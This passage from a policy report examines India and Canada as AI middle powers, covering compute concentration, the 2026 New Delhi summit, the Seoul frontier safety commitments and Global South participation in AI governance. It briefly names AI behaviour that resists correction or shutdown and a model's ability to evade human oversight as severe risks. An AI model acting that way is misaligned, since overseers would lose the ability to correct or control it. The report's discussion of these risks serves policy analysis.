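# Middle powers in frontier AI safety diplomacy: India and Canada

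## What is an AI middle power, and how do India and Canada differ?

AI middle powers are countries that build none of the world's most capable AI models but still have some influence over how those models reach people. India and Canada both fit this description, since American and Chinese firms develop the leading models. India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026 and claims to speak for developing countries. Canada has a government AI safety institute, a long research tradition and a prime minister, Mark Carney, who has made cooperation among middle powers a foreign-policy doctrine.

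### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and translate a letter. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Developers train and run models using compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Capability is hard to put into one number, so some laws set thresholds by training compute instead. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model on which others build products) trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of measure, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, according to tables from the research group Epoch AI. Ten thousand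 of them would take almost four months to reach California's threshold at full speed, and real training runs are slower. Legislators have chosen different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Very few countries have large amounts of AI computing power. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The panel's 40 scientists come from every region and serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026), which is one reason diplomats can quote the figures without seeming to take a side.

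The shares match Epoch AI's data for May 2025, so they are a year and a half old. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace held, the total is now about six times what it was in May 2025, and the national shares may have shifted. A laboratory in Toronto or Bengaluru can also rent chips in Virginia, so a machine's location does not establish who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same caveat, noting that many of these machines sell their capacity through the cloud.

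The ownership of the chips is less reassuring. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A data centre's location can also overstate how much compute its host country controls. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, which will belong to Meta. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* compares that sum with the Canadian government's C$2 billion.

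Model counts show much the same pattern. The UN panel reports 59 "notable" models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else, with private firms producing 91% of the total. Stanford HAI, using a February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database, counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea and one for Canada. India is not among the places it charts. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", since Epoch AI's curators include models for high citation counts or historical interest. The number of frontier models from outside the United States and China is therefore smaller than 13, perhaps much smaller.

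At some steps further up the supply chain, one company has 80% or more of the world market. The panel's examples are ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them. Some middle powers thus have a bottleneck of their own to bargain with, but none of these three firms is Indian or Canadian.

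### Risks without control

AI risks extend beyond the countries where the chips are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can generate them, but people can produce them wherever the model is available. The same is true of help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Training sets these traits, and every product that runs on the model inherits them.

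Middle powers such as India and Canada face a problem in AI diplomacy because they bear the risks of models made by foreign companies that they, in Schwab and colleagues' words, "cannot license or tax". Their governments can punish a citizen who misuses a model and regulate a bank or hospital that buys one, but the company made the decisions that determined whether the model was safe or dangerous.

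The phrase is a little too strong, because the European Union, which Schwab and colleagues include in their sample, imposes duties on foreign developers as a condition of entering its market. But the phrase fairly describes a single country with a smaller market and no such law.

Countries that depend on foreign AI systems can also lose access to them. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the episode as proof that the danger is real. The UN panel covers both problems when it describes most UN member states as dependent on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local conditions.

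### From middle power to AI middle power

Nineteenth-century writers used the term "middle power" for European countries that lay between the great powers. During the Cold War, most definitions were based on a state's position, meaning its size, strength, population and location. The political scientists Cooper, Higgott and Nossal then proposed defining middle powers by their conduct instead. They counted states that worked through institutions, built coalitions on particular issues and sought outcomes that benefited everyone. Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries were the standard examples.

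Higgott (2026), who helped develop the model of middle powers as good international citizens, now writes that they were never as good as the model suggested. He adds that current middle powers hedge, siding with one great power on one issue and with its rival on the next. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, go further and question whether the concept still describes any state.

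Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Leicht, an analyst whose January 2025 essay helped to set the usage, meant "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". That definition depends on wealth, and India may not meet it. Schwab and colleagues dropped it because it would exclude countries whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in their sample. They define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models at the point of creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how people use models and what developers must show. They also count participation in international AI negotiations as part of a country's weight. Their definition does not require good conduct, so states that hedge can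 qualify too.

Canada is hard to classify because Cohere, a Canadian company with some public funding, trains and releases its own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues apply California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They consider a country to host a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Cohere's models fall below it, as do those of Mistral AI in France, so both countries count as middle powers.

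The 10^26 threshold will soon be outdated because it is fixed, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Cohere could soon cross the threshold and still trail far behind the leading developers. Canada would then no longer count as a middle power under this test, but it would have no more say over OpenAI or Anthropic. The reasoning behind the test will stay relevant longer than the number. It concerns whether a government can influence developers where they set a model's capabilities, and Canada's government cannot do that for the most capable models.

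### What such a country can do

An AI middle power can exert influence in six ways. It can convene, since the host of a summit has a large say in who attends and what is discussed. It can study and test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and failures through a government body called a safety institute. It can do research that other governments rely on, as when the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel. It can regulate by attaching conditions to the sale or use of models on its territory, though few middle powers have yet done so in binding law. It can build its own compute or control something in developers' supply chain, such as energy, minerals or memory chips. It can also form coalitions, so that several countries with mid-sized markets make the same demand at once.

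Eleven of Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions have a safety institute or something close to it. Only the European AI Office has the power to act on the results of an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, while the other ten bodies measure and advise. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is among those that run evaluations themselves, with developers taking part by agreement. The IndiaAI Safety Institute publishes methods for others to apply. The Canadian institute is often confused with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also abbreviated CAISI.

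### Where India and Canada start from

Schwab and colleagues score each country's weight in AI governance out of ten by averaging six groups of indicators. Canada gets 6.74 and India 6.67, placing them sixth and seventh of the nineteen countries ranked, though the two countries are very different.

| | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Population and market | More than 1.4 billion people, low income per head | Just over 40 million people, high income per head |
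| Research base | No model in Stanford HAI's 2025 chart | Early home of deep learning; one notable model in 2025 |
| Alliances | BRICS member; partner country at the 2026 G7 summit | Member of NATO and the G7 |
| Washington and Beijing | Works with the US on security, disputes its tariffs, negotiates with China over the border | In a trade war with the US, its main security ally; less room to play Beijing off against it |
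| Priorities for AI | Access, skills and use in public services | Economic return on its research; less reliance on US firms |

Canada outscores India on economic influence, 7.31 to 6.16, because of how the score is calculated. It combines a country's ranks by population, income per head, foreign investment and AI investment with a measure of how widely people use AI for their level of income, but it leaves out the total size of the economy. A developer that wants users might well rank India's market above Canada's. India leads clearly on defence (9.68 to 7.92) and narrowly on resources and computing infrastructure, while Canada is well ahead on democracy and AI-governance institutions (6.94 to 4.64).

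Canada's greatest strength in AI is its research. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed that deep learning works, and AlexNet, which Hinton built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, showed how much better neural networks recognise images when trained on graphics chips. Bengio's group in Montreal made advances in next-word prediction and attention, two foundations of today's language models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American companies turned this work into products, largely by buying Canadian ventures and hiring Canadian-trained researchers. Scientists listen to Canada because of this history, but it gives the Canadian government no control over the companies that profited.

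India has no comparable claim on the origins of the field, although it too has a scientist on the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran. Its case for being an AI middle power rests more on how widely AI is used there. The panel cites AI screening for diabetic eye disease that has reached over 600,000 people in India, and it credits the result partly to a care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Reliance Industries also plans a one-gigawatt supercomputer at Jamnagar in Gujarat, according to Epoch AI. It is to run on Nvidia processors, which would leave India dependent on an American supplier.

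India and Canada are closer in diplomacy than their alliances suggest. Both belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI and to the group of countries that back the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, and they score almost the same on participation in international AI governance (8.93 for Canada, 8.69 for India). They differ in how freely they can act. According to Higgott, India sides with the United States against China's growing presence in the Indian Ocean but still buys Russian oil. Canada has rebuffed President Trump at great economic cost while keeping its security ties through NATO. In AI, the pressure to take sides now comes from two organised camps. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and the World AI Cooperation Organization,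 which China proposed and 29 countries have signed up to establish.

Priorities may divide India and Canada more than geopolitics does. The organisers of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A developing country can easily defend that order, and the two goals overlap more than the ranking implies. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so work on local data is partly safety work in a country with as many languages as India.

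Canada's concerns reflect its wealth and a feeling that it gave its inventions away. It published the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and has changed course several times since. The latest version, AI for All, came out in June 2026 and aims to protect Canadians from harm, spread the use of AI, build infrastructure under Canadian control and help domestic firms grow. The Council on Foreign Relations sees three tracks in the government's current approach: domestic capacity, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues. Critics object that most of the strategy is voluntary.

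## What did India's AI summit achieve for safety?

India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 drew more signatures than any earlier AI summit, but it produced no new commitments on the severe risks of frontier models. Ninety-one countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "safety". A group of AI developers also promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither addresses the dangers that prompted governments to start holding these summits. It is less clear whether India gave up something it could have kept, which depends partly on how much the earlier summits had secured.

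### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The British government held the first summit in the series, a small meeting closed to the public, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. TIME says the series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries, including India, the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, as did the European Union. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that countries and companies also agreed that states should test next-generation models before release. Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU then set up safety institutes.

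The second summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, went furthest on frontier risk. Leaders of ten countries, including Canada, and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry), which called for more safety institutes and a network to connect them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless mitigated. Among these risks, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions help with biological and chemical weapons, and the law firm Freshfields adds a model's ability to evade human oversight. Freshfields also notes that China did not sign. India did not sign the leaders' declaration, but it signed the ministers' statement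 and so promised to work on thresholds before the next summit.

France hosted the previous summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and access to computing infrastructure. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued there that AI governance should also mean access for developing countries, and offered to host the next summit. Much of the New Delhi agenda had therefore already come up in Paris a year earlier.

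Britain and the United States began dropping the word "safety" before India took over the summit. Both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. J.D. Vance, the US vice president, complained of excessive European regulation and wanted governments to talk about opportunity. The statement also left out the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

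Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration refers to "AI safety":

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" | Endorsers | Main result on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Shared account of the risks; agreement on state testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement | Promises of thresholds, from ministers and from companies |
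| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No shared thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No commitment |

A word count is a crude measure, because governments can discuss a danger under another name. In New Delhi they mostly did not.

### What governments signed in New Delhi

India organised the summit around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or working groups. The groups covered human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Each group produced a voluntary output, such as a set of principles or a platform, and has a short passage in the declaration.

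The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (full text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) devotes two paragraphs to safe and trusted AI. Signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis of public trust and economic benefit, and that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear. The declaration does not mention concerns about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, or governments' earlier discussions of testing models before release.

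Some of this looks like deliberate editing. The working group's title was "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that the group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help countries of the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The declaration instead has a Trusted AI Commons, which is very probably the same project but is described as a platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt.

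The repository of tests is the summit's most relevant product for safety. Most governments cannot afford to design their own tests, so a health ministry, for example, could borrow them from the repository. But the repository is useful only if its tests are good, and AI benchmarks go out of date quickly. Borrowed tests also would not give a ministry access to a model before its release, or any power over a developer whose model failed.

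The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for sharing access to "foundational AI resources", such as compute, datasets and open models, and for supporting local innovation. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, a little over a quarter of the number that backed the declaration. The declaration's other backers only "take note" of the Charter, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without adopting it.

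India's other flagship, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. Each entry records the results, the partners, and the money, skills and technology needed to repeat the project elsewhere. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with a similar common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, which helped to build the collection, recommend adding failures, including deployments that harmed users. This would make the collection much more useful for safety, since an official choosing a medical chatbot needs to know where similar ones went wrong. They also warn that the collection will deteriorate without permanent staff and funding.

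Delegates had little chance to change the declaration once they reached New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The list of signatories was still blank, but the text matches the final version almost word for word, and negotiators had already left out frontier risk.

That list kept growing after the summit, which explains most of the conflicting totals. On 21 February, when India released the declaration, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Reports of 88 add the countries and organisations together. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the Indian ministry's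 total to 91, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's copy lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it seems to date from between 21 and 24 February.

The figure of 92, which is harder to explain, appears in essays by Singh and colleagues published at the end of April. One essay gives "over ninety-two countries and international organizations", while another gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which would make 94. Neither names an additional signatory. The best-supported number is 91, which an Indian government magazine was still printing in the second half of March.

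The signatories are a broad group that includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and all the G7 countries, even the two that had refused to sign in Paris. The absence of Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan matters more for India's claim to speak for developing countries.

### What the developers promised

On 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced two voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

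Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) adds that companies may publish directly or through international collaborations. Under the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they are to work together on tests of how well AI systems perform in different languages and cultures, especially languages that existing tests neglect.

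The most detailed account is The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), by a consultancy. It gives a deadline for the usage data, which is the next summit, and expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. It names eleven signatories:

- Seven from North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
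- Four from India: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

Singh and colleagues give a total of thirteen without a full list. They call all of them frontier developers, which is generous to several.

The deadline for the usage data has not passed, and it will be difficult to tell what the commitment caused. Anthropic had been publishing reports on the economic uses of its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. More reports from those two companies would show little about the summit's influence. A first serious report from a company that had never published one would be better evidence. On languages, The Asia Group records one early step, Anthropic's announcement at the summit that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations working in India. That project was presumably already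 under way, since it was announced in the same week as the commitment.

The language commitment is the more original of the two. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind and credits years of pressure from researchers and civil society, but also explains why it could turn into box-checking. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often make new tests by translating English ones, and a translated test can miss what people need to know. For example, tuberculosis is far more common in India than in most Western countries, so an American health test translated into Hindi may contain few of the questions Indian patients would ask about it. The paper recommends that outside experts run the tests independently of the companies and that companies publish detailed results,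 but the commitments, as reported, require neither.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, puts both promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". That label fits the promise on usage data poorly, and whether it fits the one on language tests depends on what the companies choose to test. Models are often less safe outside English, so testing whether a model refuses to help with a weapon as reliably in Bengali as in English would be frontier safety work. But a company could also meet the commitment by testing only the quality of its model's Bengali.

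### How the Seoul commitments differ

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went much closer to the decisions that make a model dangerous or safe. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, sets out a procedure:

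1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
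4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company was to publish a safety framework along these lines before the Paris summit. The New Delhi commitments contain nothing comparable, so a developer could fulfil both while releasing a model it believed to be dangerous.

The Seoul commitments are much weaker than binding rules, though. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They may change their approach if they explain why, and they face no penalty for a breach.

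The Seoul commitments also did less for middle powers than for the countries where developers are based. They give a special role to "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where companies have their headquarters. These governments may contribute to the thresholds, and companies should share details too sensitive to publish with them or with other trusted actors. Of the original sixteen companies, one (Cohere) is based in Canada and none is based in India. OpenAI's home government is the US government, and the commitments do not oblige the company to tell Canada or India more than it tells the public.

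In this respect the New Delhi summit was slightly better for outsiders. If companies keep the first promise, every government will receive the same usage data at the same time. India has more reason than most to want this data, since Anthropic said during the summit that India had become its second-largest market.

The Seoul promises also remain in place. All seven North American companies on The Asia Group's list had signed them in 2024, and signing in New Delhi did not release them. But India missed the chance to follow up. It could have asked how close the companies' models had come to the companies' own thresholds, or which safeguards they had since relaxed. Asking would have required neither a treaty nor an American signature. The companies might have refused to answer, given the White House's attitude, but even a refusal would have been informative.

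### Was the breadth worth the loss of content?

People who think that India traded safety for investment can point to the summit itself. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a participants' account that praises much of the event, calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000. In *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), attendees told NBC News that the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but drew fewer of the leaders who make policy. India also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, during the week.

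Investment was India's clearest success at the summit. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, but the largest pledges cover much longer periods. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035.

One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and China endorsed the declaration, so its absence should not be read as a boycott. It was still a loss for safety. Bletchley had been unusual because American and Chinese officials discussed frontier risk in the same meeting, and endorsing a declaration remotely does not replace that discussion.

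Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He argued that policies built around safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

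The claim about developing countries has some force against broad regulation, because a small firm in Nairobi or Pune can afford fewer lawyers than Google can. It has very little force against promises like those made in Seoul, which apply to companies that build frontier models. Developing countries other than China have almost no such companies. Kratsios also used the speech to sell American AI. He announced loans, technical volunteers and partnerships that would help other countries buy American chips and models, which he presented as the practical route to sovereignty.

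Several people who work on safety left disappointed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome. That was to be expected given the draft of 10 February. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, was more positive. He thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped that they would begin a process leading to binding agreements.

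Favourable assessments judge the summit by what was politically possible. The Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris and had withdrawn from several international organisations. Brookings suggests that the administration's signature in New Delhi may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while it opposes binding rules and new global bodies. Singh and colleagues go further and see the endorsement of the G7, China and Russia as proof that a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. They expect later hosts to find the new direction hard to reverse.

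This argument has some merit. A forum that the United States boycotts has limited influence over frontier models, since most frontier developers are American. Developing countries also have good reason to prefer a summit about clinics and schools to one about dangers they had no part in creating. And India kept the summit series going when it might have shrunk to a European meeting.

The American signature is weak evidence of openness, because Washington did not have to concede anything to sign. The declaration is only a few pages long but contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and its preamble includes respect for national sovereignty. The US government could therefore endorse the text without contradiction a day after Kratsios rejected global governance. The declaration has no content on frontier risk, so its 91 endorsers did not reach even a weak agreement on that subject. Their agreement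 on other matters may well be worth having.

Defenders of the summit have a stronger case when they point to the events around the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the new *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI that covers dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments in some detail. Other sessions discussed how models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. Research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Brookings concludes that safety is persisting as a practical problem of testing and standards. That seems right, but specialists brought this work to New Delhi themselves, and the governments' declaration gave them no mandate to continue it.

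### What Switzerland plans for 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back a form of the word "safety", which India's negotiators left out. The change is small, and "safe use" emphasises the people who use a model more than the company that trains it.

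The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Singh and colleagues had already proposed that Switzerland open talks on a CERN-like institution to audit AI models independently, since few governments can pay for such work alone. The published Swiss plans don't go that far. The government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches meant to outlast the summit. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, a sensible precaution after the New Delhi summit.

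Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said in July that he wants developing countries to take part fully and governance to be "operational", as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. The announced priorities do not include shared thresholds for frontier models, which ministers had hoped to propose by early 2025. Preparatory meetings open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society will run until the Geneva summit, so countries still have time to ask for thresholds to return to the agenda. The summit after that is due to be held in the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

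## Do Global South countries have a say in AI safety?

Developing countries, known in diplomacy as the Global South, now have a seat in the main United Nations forum on AI, but that forum cannot make binding rules. They have very little influence over how companies build, test and release frontier models.

People who debate this question often use "inclusion" to mean three things. It can mean taking part when governments write the rules, having officials and scientists who can judge a technical proposal and draft a better one, or having a share of the technology, such as chips, models and the income they bring. Gaining one of these does not guarantee the others. A government can sign a declaration without employing anyone who can test a model, and it can accept free computing time without any say in which models are safe to release.

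### Who has had a seat

The clearest case of exclusion is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. None came from Africa or South Asia. Schwab and colleagues point out that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, when the text was already open for signature.

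Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in February 2025 during the Paris summit, just before a Council of Europe event on African engagement in AI governance. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Uruguay was the only one from Latin America, Africa or South Asia, and India had not signed. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, but so far only the EU has ratified it.

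On frontier safety, the developing countries that missed the talks lost less than the list of negotiators suggests. Joining the talks would have given Kenya or India a say on human rights in AI, but hardly any control over what OpenAI does before it releases a model. The convention exempts national security, as well as research and development unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other measures".

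Other forums are more open, though they have less legal force:

| Forum | Participation from the Global South | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Four OECD members; other adherents include Brazil and Egypt | Not binding |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Near-universal, as UNESCO has 194 member states | Not binding |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Five Latin American negotiators; one has signed | Binding once in force |
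| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026 | All 193 UN member states | No power to make binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Mainly large emerging economies; few African states | Founding agreement signed; no clear commitments yet |

The first three rows draw on *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), a survey of who took part in which forum. Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. Their central demand is that these countries help create agreements from the start, since a government that joins after the drafting can only accept or refuse.

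Their evidence stops in July 2025, before India hosted a summit and the UN forum first met, so representation has improved since. Okolo also has first-hand knowledge of the UN's work as a policy specialist at its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the AI Now Institute.

Developing countries have also built their own forums. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and 49 of its 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Latin American and Caribbean governments produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in 2023. None of these texts binds a frontier developer, but they could help a group of small states agree on a position before a global negotiation.

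### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond.

Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries and one is from India, a far broader membership than the Council of Europe's negotiations had. But members serve as individuals, so having a Senegalese scientist on the panel does not give Senegal a vote.

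The United Nations panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel argues that the "AI divide" is a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in access to it. It cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Rich countries have a milder version of this problem, since most of their governments also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

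The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That is probably wise for a body that has to keep the trust of both the United States and China. But it helps well-staffed governments most, because they can turn a scientific finding into a negotiating demand on their own. A small foreign ministry would have gained more from a list of options.

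The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. All 193 member states could take part, so the figure of 118 excluded countries is out of date, at least formally. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) calls the Dialogue the UN's first universal platform for discussing AI governance, but says it is not a regulator. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

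Opinions of the session differ. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion that policy specialists held two weeks later. More than one participant thought Global South governments had received their first real opportunity to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would follow. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year term. The forum where developing countries are best represented could therefore close within a year unless governments renew it.

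### What the consultation does and does not show

In the six-month consultation before the Geneva session, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This does not necessarily mean that poor countries want development and that safety is the concern of activists and scientists.

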